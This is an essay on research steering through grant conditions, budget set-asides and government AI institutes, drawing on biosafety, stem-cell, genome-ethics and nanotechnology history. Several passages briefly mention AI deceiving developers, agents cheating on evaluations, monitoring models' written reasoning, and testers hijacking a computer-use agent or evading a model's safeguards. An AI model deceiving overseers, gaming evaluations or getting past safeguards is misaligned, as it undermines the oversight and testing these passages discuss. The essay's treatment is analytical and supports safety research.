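NSF required universities to adopt TCP/IP before they could join its network. Funders attach conditions to grants in the same way. If a recipient breaks them, the funder can suspend or cancel the funding, or refuse to make new awards.

The rules often cover the whole institution. Suppose a university receives $300 million a year from the NIH, and one of its biologists runs a $200,000 project funded by a foundation. If the university has promised to apply the NIH's safety rules in all its laboratories, it will make the biologist follow them too, because it could otherwise lose 1,500 times the project's budget.

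Most conditions govern how researchers work and leave them free to choose the subject. A condition steers a field when it makes one subject so slow, expensive or risky that people choose another. (Screening proposals for politically unwelcome words is a different practice, closer to canceling research.)

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some of them worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless laboratory bacterium into a dangerous one. In 1973 they raised the problem with the National Academy of Sciences, whose panel asked scientists to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risk. About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended that the precautions for each experiment match its likely danger. The NIH turned this recommendation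 into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines described four levels of laboratory containment. The lowest was for work with harmless organisms, and the highest required airlocks, special ventilation and protective clothing. A committee at each institution, now called an Institutional Biosafety Committee, checked that experiments used the right level. The first version also barred researchers from deliberately releasing altered organisms into the environment.

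Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, insisted on guidelines for recombinant DNA research rather than a law because the agency could revise them quickly. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists followed them partly out of professional obligation and partly for fear of losing NIH money. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 and passed none. The NIH relaxed its rules as experiments proved safer than people had feared. In 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with a weakened strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of all studies used, and in 1981 it exempted research with that strain. Two scientists proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH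 funding.

At first the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines bound only research that the agency funded. Other federal agencies soon agreed to impose them on their own grantees. Accounts differ on what private laboratories did. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reported that most industries had decided to comply voluntarily. The National Library of Medicine says that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories then using the technique to comply. Johnson's account fits the dates better. The FDA did not announce plans to propose regulations until December 1978, and a Senate bill of January 1980 would have required people not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, which suggests that officials didn't already know about all of it. But Johnson gives no count of the companies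 that complied.

Companies had reasons to go along. Some of the bills would have required licenses, and one type would have stopped all the research until the government had assessed the risk. Cities were also acting, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, set up a committee to inspect laboratories. A single national standard written by scientists was probably the mildest outcome a company could expect.

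Much of the compliance would have happened without the NIH's threat to withdraw money, since the scientists themselves had asked for limits. The condition mattered more for those less willing to comply, and it made institutions set up committees that outlasted the original scare. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of this research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. That is weak evidence that the rules worked, because many scientists concluded within a few years that the early fears had been exaggerated.

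The NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. Its August draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend them from altered DNA to nearly all laboratory research involving biological hazards. The new rules would apply throughout any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the experiment. The agency also asked for ideas on encouraging compliance at institutions it doesn't fund, over which it still has no direct authority after 50 years.

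### Dangerous pathogens

The government has used the same power to stop experiments as well as to make them safer. In October 2014 it paused new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious, and asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after the health department had drawn up a process for reviewing such proposals individually.

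In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen dangerous new abilities, and to write a stricter policy. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal money for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an organism spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist useful drugs, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that might fall under the ban needs a recommendation from a new independent board, which should normally answer within 90 days.

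Scientists must certify in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the certifications that a proposal falls outside it. A scientist or university that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Universities must check all their life-science research against the definitions and report any privately funded work that meets them.

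The definitions leave a lot to judgment. Suppose a microbiologist exposes tuberculosis bacteria to a new antibiotic to learn how resistance develops. The list includes experiments that make bacteria resistant to a useful drug, so the legality of this one depends on whether experts think the result could seriously harm society. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news feature, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, told the magazine that the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

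A vague rule with a heavy penalty probably steers researchers further than intended. A university that could lose its funding has little reason to defend a borderline experiment, and a young scientist can avoid the problem by studying something else. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead. There is still a good argument for the broad wording, because the policies it replaces relied on lists of organisms and experiments, which are easy to follow but miss any danger nobody has thought to list.

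It is too early to measure the policy's effect. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January to set up their review panels. The 2025 suspension continues until the new system is running. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, though it warns that failing to do so may affect whether they can get federal grants and contracts later.

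### What the stem-cell limits did

The best-measured restrictive condition applied to research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists usually obtain them by destroying embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing stem-cell lines but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines, but they had to keep that work physically and organizationally separate from anything the federal government paid for. The approved lines were also poorly suited to developing treatments, because most were contaminated by the mouse cells they had been grown on.

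*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared American and foreign papers that cited 16 important early studies of stem cells. Because America's share of world science was falling anyway, the paper also used a second field for comparison. This was RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, which also began growing rapidly in 1998 after an American discovery but faced no new restrictions.

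In simplified form, their measure is:

*shortfall* = 1 − (*S*₁ / *S*₀) / (*R*₁ / *R*₀)

*S* is the number of American stem-cell papers for each foreign one, and *R* is the same ratio for RNA interference. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the policy. Suppose both ratios start at 1. After the policy, American teams publish 30 stem-cell papers for every 70 foreign ones (*S*₁ = 0.43) and 45 RNA interference papers for every 55 foreign ones (*R*₁ = 0.82). The shortfall is 1 − 0.43 / 0.82, or about 48%.

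The real shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Rich universities recovered best. Output at the top 25 American universities returned almost to the expected level after 2003, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments also promised money, but little of it arrived in time to explain the start of the recovery. American scientists with foreign co-authors fell behind only in 2001, perhaps because their partners could do the work that couldn't be done with federal money.

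Some of the early drop may not have been caused by the policy. Output was already well below expectations in 2001, even though Bush announced the limits only in August and papers take months to appear. Uncertainty after the 2000 election probably discouraged researchers too. The policy also allowed the first federal grants for this research, which came to about $24 million in 2005, so refusing to fund it at all might have done more damage.

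It is also hard to tell how many scientists changed subject. Furman and colleagues found a smaller effect when they used research on animal and adult stem cells as the comparison, and they suspect scientists had moved between that research and the restricted area. If so, the limits steered people, but the study doesn't show how many moved or whether they came back.

### Broader impacts and ethics reviews

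Funders can also ask scientists to think about consequences without forbidding anything. Since 1997, NSF has judged proposals partly on their "broader impacts", or potential to benefit society. Applicants can meet this criterion without changing their research, for instance by offering a summer program for high-school students. The criterion also focuses on benefits, and in a submission, scholars at Stanford's AI institute and its ethics review urged NSF to ask about possible harm as well (Stanford HAI, 2024).

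Since 2020, applicants for AI grants from a Stanford institute have had to describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. A panel from several disciplines reviews the statements, and the institute releases the money only after the review is complete. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organizers began requiring specific changes to the project's design.

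In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 grants, according to *ESR* (2021). It asked for further responses from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. The team behind one large project wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether software designed to keep students engaged would focus on those least likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present.

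The organizers surveyed the leaders of the small projects, and 66% replied. Of those, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, and all said they would go through it again. If the review influenced none of the people who didn't reply, the figure for all the leaders would be about 38%. Some respondents had applied because of the review, and the organizers had no record of what anyone would have done without it. Still, the figure is high for a process that rejected nobody. The survey measured the researchers' own impressions, though, and comparing their proposals before and after the review would give better evidence.

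By late 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. The panels raised bias in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The seven most common concerns don't include an AI system pursuing goals its developers never intended. That omission may be reasonable for the projects Stanford funds, but it suggests that reviewers will mostly find the kinds of risk they already study. A funder that cares about alignment would need to put alignment researchers on the panel.

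### Conditions for AI research

A funder of AI research could start by requiring evaluations. It could keep the burden reasonable by following the biosafety rules, which require little of low-risk work. A student who trains a small model to recognize birdsong would need no review. A team that gives an AI agent access to real bank accounts would have to test it first and explain to a local committee how it would limit any damage. Testing need not be expensive, since it can take far less computing power than training.

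Incident reports would help other laboratories avoid the same mistake. The NIH's existing rules require institutions to report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. A table of the proposed changes from NIH (2026) lists specific events, such as an infection that somebody may have caught in the laboratory. An AI funder would need a similarly concrete list, which might include an AI agent accessing a computer without permission or someone stealing a model's weights. People will report such incidents only if they don't expect to lose their grant for doing so. A funder could promise not to penalize anyone who reports promptly, and penalize only those who conceal an incident.

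Open data and open licenses would let outsiders check results and let companies use a new safety method without negotiating for it. But some safety research shouldn't be fully open. If a team publishes its test questions, developers may train on them, which would make later scores less reliable. A team that deliberately trains a model to deceive people may not want to release the model. A sensible condition would require such teams to publish their methods and results, and to share the rest with a public institute such as AISI.

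The main objection to steering AI through grant conditions is that private companies build the most capable systems with their own money. In 1976 the NIH supported most of the research its guidelines covered, whereas training Grok 4 cost about 800 times as much as an average Alignment Project grant. Strict conditions on public grants might therefore burden the academics who study AI's dangers without affecting the companies that create them. Testing whether an evaluation can catch a deceptive model requires building one, so strict conditions could even discourage safety research, and tuberculosis researchers now have a similar problem.

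Companies might follow the rules anyway, as most of industry apparently did with recombinant DNA. Adopting a ready-made standard is easier than inventing one, and universities train many of the people AI companies hire. But companies in the 1970s were also watching Congress consider much harsher rules, and the NIH had loosened its guidelines several times by the time Johnson reported widespread compliance. An AI company might behave differently without a threat of legislation or a standard that is easy to meet.

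Governments can also attach conditions to computing time. Britain gives small companies cloud credits, so these conditions would reach start-ups as well as universities. They wouldn't reach the largest AI companies, which don't need public machines.

A government agency that buys AI services could use the contract to require the seller to run the same evaluations and report the same kinds of incidents as a grant recipient. If the company sells everyone the same model, its other customers would benefit too. But a company can build a separate product for the government, much as Harvard kept its privately funded stem-cell work apart. A contract would also normally cover only the model on sale, not unreleased models the company uses internally. The government could ask to cover those as well, but a company with plenty of other customers might then turn the contract down.

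## Reserving part of a technology's budget for its risks

Conditions on grants make each team deal with the dangers of its own project. A funder can also use a set-aside, which reserves a fixed share of a technology's research budget for studying the dangers of the technology as a whole. If a government spends $400 million a year on a technology and reserves 5%, research on its harms gets $20 million, however strong the competing proposals are. That sum rises and falls with the technology's budget, which may have little to do with how dangerous the technology is.

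### The genome project's 5%

The best-known set-aside is the Human Genome Project's money for ethics. James Watson, who led the NIH's part of the project, announced it at a press conference in October 1988. No large American science program had reserved money for ethics before. Planners expected the project to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995). The NIH began by reserving 3% of its genome budget and raised this to 5% in 1991. Its partner, the Department of Energy, reserved 3% after Senator Al Gore pressed one of the department's officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress made 5% the NIH's legal minimum.

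The money pays for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Early calls for proposals listed nine topics, including privacy, fairness in insurance and employment, and past misuses of genetics such as eugenics. The NIH program's budget was $1.57 million in 1990. By 2023 it had grown to $23.53 million, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). In 2020, about two-thirds of the budget went to projects that researchers had proposed, and 18% went to training.

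Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, credit the program with creating a field. Before it began, they write, almost nobody had published on the social effects of a new technology, apart from narrow technology assessments and some sociological studies. Researchers have since produced thousands of articles and books, and the program has trained several generations of specialists. Other countries copied it. The Dutch government reserved 4% of a €189 million genomics budget for similar research in 2001, and some Norwegian programs still set aside 2% to 5%. Two of the three work at a center that the program funds, so they are hardly neutral, but probably no one else would have paid for this much work in the early 1990s.

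The NIH has never stopped funding the program, so the program can't be used to test whether researchers stay in the field after funding ends. The Department of Energy did eventually close its smaller program, and following its former grantees would show whether they stayed in the field.

The program's effect on policy is more disputed. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired its working group, recalled Watson saying he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, an article on ethics in large science projects, quotes a milder remark by Watson, that the program "kept us from being attacked."

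At first the working group tried to influence policy. It set up task forces on insurance and privacy, and a draft law on genetic privacy came out of the program. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. Andrews resigned, accusing Collins's center of interfering. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had limits, since it was not a free-standing commission. The other members left after an outside review, and the committees that replaced the group mostly advised on grants. Troy Duster, the sociologist who briefly took over from Andrews, thought the 95-to-5 split between mapping genes and studying the consequences was absurd, and suggested 50:50.

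Some ELSI research did reach lawmakers and judges. Dolan and colleagues list the 2008 federal law against genetic discrimination among its results. They also say the research informed a report used as evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics, a company that held patents on human genes. Many other people were pushing for both outcomes, so the program's share of the credit is uncertain. The basic difficulty, which a House committee pointed out in 1992, was that the program was designed mainly to support academic research. Its grants produced papers, but no official had the job of turning them into rules. Dolan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to demand that every ELSI program change policy, but they want funders to say clearly who is responsible for turning research into policy.

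### Counting nanotechnology safety

Nanotechnology uses materials between about 1 and 100 billionths of a meter across, which can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. Some carbon nanotubes, for example, scar the lungs of laboratory animals. The US government has coordinated its nanotechnology research through the National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001, but without reserving a fixed share for safety. Each agency decided what to spend on environmental, health and safety research and reported the amount. The reported total rose from $38 million in 2006 (3% of all federal nanotechnology funding) to $90 million in 2010 (5%), according to *Nanotechnology* (2012), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

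GAO had already checked the 2006 figure project by project. Its staff separately read abstracts and grant applications, judged whether each project's main purpose was to study risk, and discussed doubtful cases with the agencies. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) concluded that 22 of 119 projects should not have been counted. Several were using nanotechnology to filter water or clean up polluted soil, which may be good for the environment but does not show whether the materials are harmful. The initiative had dropped its category for environmental applications in 2005, and officials moved the leftover projects into the closest remaining one, so the agencies do not seem to have been cheating.

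The initiative's 2008 safety strategy counted 246 projects worth $68 million in 2006. Andrew Maynard's project at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington sorted these into four grades of relevance to risk, using their published abstracts. Maynard (2008), a former government scientist, told a House committee that only 62 were highly relevant and that these had received about $13 million.

| Audit | Year of spending | Reported as safety research | Judged to be about risk |
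|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2008 | 2006 | 119 projects, $37 million | 97 projects, $30.5 million |
| Maynard | 2006 | 246 projects, $68 million | 62 projects, $13 million |
| GAO, 2012 | 2010 | 236 projects, $91.4 million | 193 projects, $76.0 million |

So estimates of the safety share of a $1.3 billion program ranged from 1% to 5% for a single year. Maynard's count would rise to $28.9 million, close to GAO's figure, under a looser standard that included the projects he graded "substantially" relevant.

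However, relabelling did not create the growth between 2006 and 2010. GAO doubted the labelling of about 18% of the projects in both years. At the five agencies it checked both times, spending on projects that passed its test rose from $30.5 million to $71.7 million. Inflation and money from the 2009 economic stimulus explain part of the increase, but much of it was real.

NSF ran 20 of the 22 doubtful projects in 2006 and 20 of the 43 in 2010. Its officials told GAO that they had counted projects with some relevance to safety, not only those mainly about it. The Environmental Protection Agency and the NIH, which have narrower missions, had no doubtful projects in 2006. In 2008, GAO asked the White House science office to give agencies better guidance. The office had issued none by 2012, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

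Correct labels would not have guaranteed useful research. Only five of the 97 projects that passed GAO's first audit came under exposure assessment, the study of how much of a material workers and the public encounter. In *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*, a National Research Council committee attributed this to agencies' vested interest in justifying what they already did, and their tendency to ask what they could study with their existing capabilities instead of what needed studying. The committee also saw a possible conflict of interest in making one initiative responsible for both promoting nanotechnology and checking its safety. Congress had faced a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1974 it moved the oversight of nuclear power into a separate agency.

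The National Nanotechnology Initiative objected strongly in its *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009), saying it had set its research priorities before it collected the list of 2006 projects. It also defended including medical research. It argued that for many of those projects it had counted only a small part of the budget, such as the cost of toxicity tests, which regulators require before approving a new treatment. Dividing a project's cost by purpose is more accurate than counting all or none of it. But a toxicity test on one drug particle reveals little about the risk to a factory worker who breathes in nanotubes, which was closer to the committee's concern.

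Maynard wanted the law to reserve at least 10% of the nanotechnology budget for research on its risks, with at least $50 million a year for specific questions that regulators and companies needed answered. The bill then before the House committee included the 10% minimum, but Congress never enacted one. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) requests $1.45 billion and divides it into five categories. None has "safety" in its name, and the closest is "responsible development".

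### A third of AI research budgets

The largest set-aside that anyone has seriously proposed is for AI. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; journal version 2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, including ways to test whether a system is inclined to use dangerous abilities and defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. They argued that without such research, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept the risk. The share is so much larger than the genome project's because Bengio and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to make AI safe, whereas the genome project's set-aside paid for studying the consequences of a map that researchers already knew how to make.

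No large AI company or public funder appears to have adopted the figure. The closest corporate commitment came earlier, in July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. The pledge was also weaker than it sounded, because it didn't cover computing power the company acquired later. If OpenAI's total quadrupled, the pledged amount would be only 5% of it.

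*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the one-third proposal alongside a newer one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which calls for minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems and safety research. In the versions he tested, committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows which safety methods will work sacrifices little, unless the safety work also makes the systems more capable. He also finds that the company should do more of its safety research early, because the knowledge then reduces every later risk. He assumes a probability of catastrophe, so his results are better evidence about timing than about how much danger a given share would remove.

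### What each share would buy in Britain

UKRI plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years. The table shows how much of that sum would be set aside under the genome project's two percentages and Bengio's one-third, and how many grants of £450,000, the average in the Alignment Project, each amount would fund.

| | Total | Share of UKRI's AI budget | Grants of £450,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | 1.7% | 60 |
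| Genome project's first share | £48 million | 3% | 107 |
| Genome project's later share | £80 million | 5% | 178 |
| Bengio and colleagues | £528 million | 33% | 1,173 |

A 3% set-aside would have paid for all 101 proposals that AISI shortlisted. A one-third set-aside would have come to £528 million over four years. AISI received a little over 800 applications, and funding all of them at the average price would have cost about £360 million, leaving UKRI with well over £150 million. Safety and ethics cover more than alignment, and more people would apply if they knew the money was coming. Even so, a funder that had to spend £528 million in four years would be under great pressure to accept weak proposals or relabel existing projects as safety research.

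The genome program avoided some of this by starting small. Its first annual budget would cover fewer than three Alignment Project grants at today's exchange rate, and it later spent part of its money training people who could use larger budgets well. UKRI could similarly begin at 3% and raise the share as it received more good applications.

Britain's current share depends on what is counted, as it did with nanotechnology. The Alignment Project's money does not come from UKRI's AI budget, and some of it is from OpenAI. AISI's budget of £60 million a year comes to £240 million over the same period, so a minister could say that Britain's AI safety spending equals 15% of UKRI's AI budget. A critic could reply that UKRI itself has promised no particular amount. The UK government's announcement of the strategy gives figures for AI in scientific discovery (up to £137 million) and for upgrading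 a Cambridge supercomputer (£36 million), but none for "responsible and trustworthy AI". The share also depends on what the total includes. Leaving out the £452 million meant for supporting companies would reduce Bengio's third to about £380 million.

### Auditing an AI set-aside

Relabelling would be harder to detect in AI than in nanotechnology. An auditor can tell research on water filters from a toxicity study by reading the abstract. But a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably counts as alignment research and also improves the product, and Gan notes that genuine safety research can advance capabilities. Measuring computing power instead of money would only partly solve this, because cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but not whether the purpose is safety.

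One possible test is to fund only projects that would not be worth doing if the technology were harmless. A study of whether nanotubes damage lungs passes, but a water filter fails because people would want cleaner water in any case. In AI, an experiment to find out whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability passes easily. Training a customer-service chatbot to follow its instructions fails, because companies would pay for it anyway. The test would exclude some work that does make AI safer, but it would keep the reserved money for research that needs it most.

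Maynard could challenge the initiative's $68 million figure only because the government had published the 246 projects behind it, and he had to estimate the funding because the list gave no amounts. A funder of AI research could publish every project it counts, with an abstract and the amount assigned to safety, and let an outside body check a random sample. If the true error rate were 18%, as in nanotechnology, a sample of 100 projects would usually estimate it to within about eight percentage points. The check would cost very little next to a set-aside of £48 million, and the funder would have a reason to label projects carefully if it knew somebody would read the abstracts.

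## Government AI institutes as researchers and agenda setters

An auditor who checks whether a project is really about AI safety has to understand the research, and few civil servants do. In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an institute that would hire people with this expertise. They are now called AISI and CAISI, respectively. Both can steer research without funding outside researchers. They choose what their own scientists study, publish software and research questions that other groups adopt, and test AI companies' models before release, which gives the companies a reason to fix particular weaknesses.

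An institute that employs scientists can assign them to a new problem, so it avoids the cost that Myers estimated for moving scientists with grants. But hiring adds fewer people to a field than it seems to. An alignment researcher who moves from Google DeepMind to AISI still works on alignment. The field grows only if the company replaces that researcher, or if an institute hires someone from another field, such as a biologist or a codebreaker.

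### What Britain's institute built

AISI had more than 100 technical staff by late 2025. In October 2026 the government gave it another £120 million, twice its planned annual budget of £60 million. Part of the money goes to grants such as those of the Alignment Project. By comparison, Congress allowed the American institute at most $10 million in 2024.

Researchers bring their interests to the institutes that hire them. AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead its research. In 2018, he and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed that people could supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them debate and judging the result. In 2025 AISI's alignment team published an outline of how debate might support a case that a system is safe, and the Alignment Project put related questions to complexity theorists. Debate was a minority interest when Irving arrived, and it would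 probably have had a smaller place in a British program designed by someone else.

AISI's widest influence may come from Inspect, the evaluation software it released as open source in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them, and a scorer. For the programming assistant with 200 repair jobs, the tasks are the broken programs, the procedure gives the model a computer and a time limit, and the scorer runs each repaired program to check whether it works. Anyone can run the same test on another model.

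Without a common format, a group that wants to use another group's test has to adapt it first. If 20 groups each want to run the other 19 groups' tests, they need 380 adaptations, but only 20 if each group converts its own tests to Inspect. AISI also supports a public library of more than 100 ready-made evaluations, which it set up with Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit behind the trading-ship experiment.

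Inspect's users include Epoch AI, Google DeepMind, the London evaluation group Apollo Research and METR, an American nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR had already written its own software before it moved to Inspect, so evaluation software would have existed without AISI. The institute's contribution was to get researchers to agree on one version. Shared software is useful, but it probably nudges researchers towards tests that a computer can run and score, and it offers little to a study that puts 124 people in front of an AI-controlled tank.

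One AISI publication seems to have changed what other people studied. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak of AISI and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research led a paper by about 40 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits. They warned that developers could easily lose this opportunity by changing how they train models, and urged them to measure how well a monitor can read each model's reasoning. In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations that measure this.

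OpenAI might well have done this work anyway. It had published its own study of reading models' reasoning in March 2025, and one of its researchers was a senior author of the July paper. AISI's contribution was to get rival companies to agree publicly that the property was worth preserving, which is similar to what DARPA's program managers did when they called a workshop. No grant was involved, so a count of funded projects would not include it.

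### Dropping "safety"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government said that AISI would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. It continued to work on alignment, and the Alignment Project opened five months later with a research agenda that treats the loss of human control over AI as a central danger.

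The American changes went further and began with the institute's partners. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members of the institute's research consortium a new cooperative agreement. In it, NIST removed the earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, dropped work on labeling synthetic content, and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Members who wanted to stay had to accept a different set of topics, so NIST was steering them with access and standing, where a funder would have used money.

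In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to rename the institute while keeping the word "safety" and largely the same responsibilities. Within days, the Commerce Department chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it". The center's new duties included representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

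The center has since changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A September 2026 executive order declared the start of what it called the era of super intelligence, and agencies have been adopting that term for AI. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page that the agency updated in November, describes the same change at NASA. Apart from the vocabulary, the duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those of June 2025. The international network that links the institutes has also replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its title with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science".

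The center's output only partly supports reading these changes as a retreat from safety research. Its research blog covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a problem close to the central concerns of alignment. A bigger change may be the instruction in its remit to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A chemist can demonstrate that a recipe works, but the danger that a future model will deceive its developers is hard to demonstrate in advance. A strict reading of the phrase would discourage the research that might demonstrate that danger. Nobody has published a breakdown of the center's staff time that would show how strictly its managers read it.

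### Testing by agreement

Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, made with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, doesn't specify which terms changed.

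By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not yet been released. Companies often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators need such versions because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. If a model declines 98 of 100 questions about making a nerve agent, the evaluators learn that its safeguards work on those 98 questions, but not what it could tell someone who got around the safeguards.

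Tests of this kind can change what a company's engineers do next. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in an OpenAI agent that controls a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with other tricks to take over the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that government testers had found a general method of evading its safeguards, which led it to redesign them rather than just patch the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own testers, who might have found the same weaknesses later.

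Outside researchers get much less from this work because they cannot see the results for unreleased models. The center's published evaluations include the Chinese systems DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the center needed no company's permission to test them or to publish. This may partly explain why outsiders can learn more about these two than about many of the 40. The center's formal duties also include comparing American and foreign systems.

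The center reaches outsiders mainly through guidance. Its latest draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on November 24, is open for comment until February 22. Uplift is the difference that access to an AI system makes to what people can do:

*uplift* = *P*(success | with the AI) − *P*(success | without it)

Suppose 200 biology students try to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, and evaluators give a randomly chosen half of them access to a chatbot. If 30 of those 100 succeed and 12 of the others do, the uplift is 18 percentage points. Small choices, such as whether the second group may use an ordinary search engine, greatly affect the result. Evaluators who follow the center's published guidance will make those choices as it recommends, so other teams can compare results. Guidance can steer a young field this way because there are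 few settled methods to displace.

Government purchasing can give companies some reason to follow such advice. The center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies choose AI products. A company that ignored the center's methods could still release its model, but it might find it harder to win federal customers.

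### Who decides which models to check

The government's 2026 framework for early access to new models gives the largest role to another agency. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified test of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and defense. Developers of models that cross a threshold, called "covered frontier models", can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners", including operators of critical infrastructure.

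The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is one of several agencies that help design the process, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that this decision lies with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1 as the deadline for the test and the framework. CAISI keeps its own agreements, which cover more kinds of risk, and is responsible for leading the unclassified evaluations.

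The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that independent research centers with secure facilities assess the test, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. A secret test also steers researchers less than a public one. The speech contests worked because anyone could see the task and try to do better, and cryptographers broke Rainbow and SIKE because NIST had published the designs. There is a fair reason for secrecy, since a published list of cyberattack tasks would help attackers and let developers train on the answers. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, so the test's influence on research depends on how often they do.

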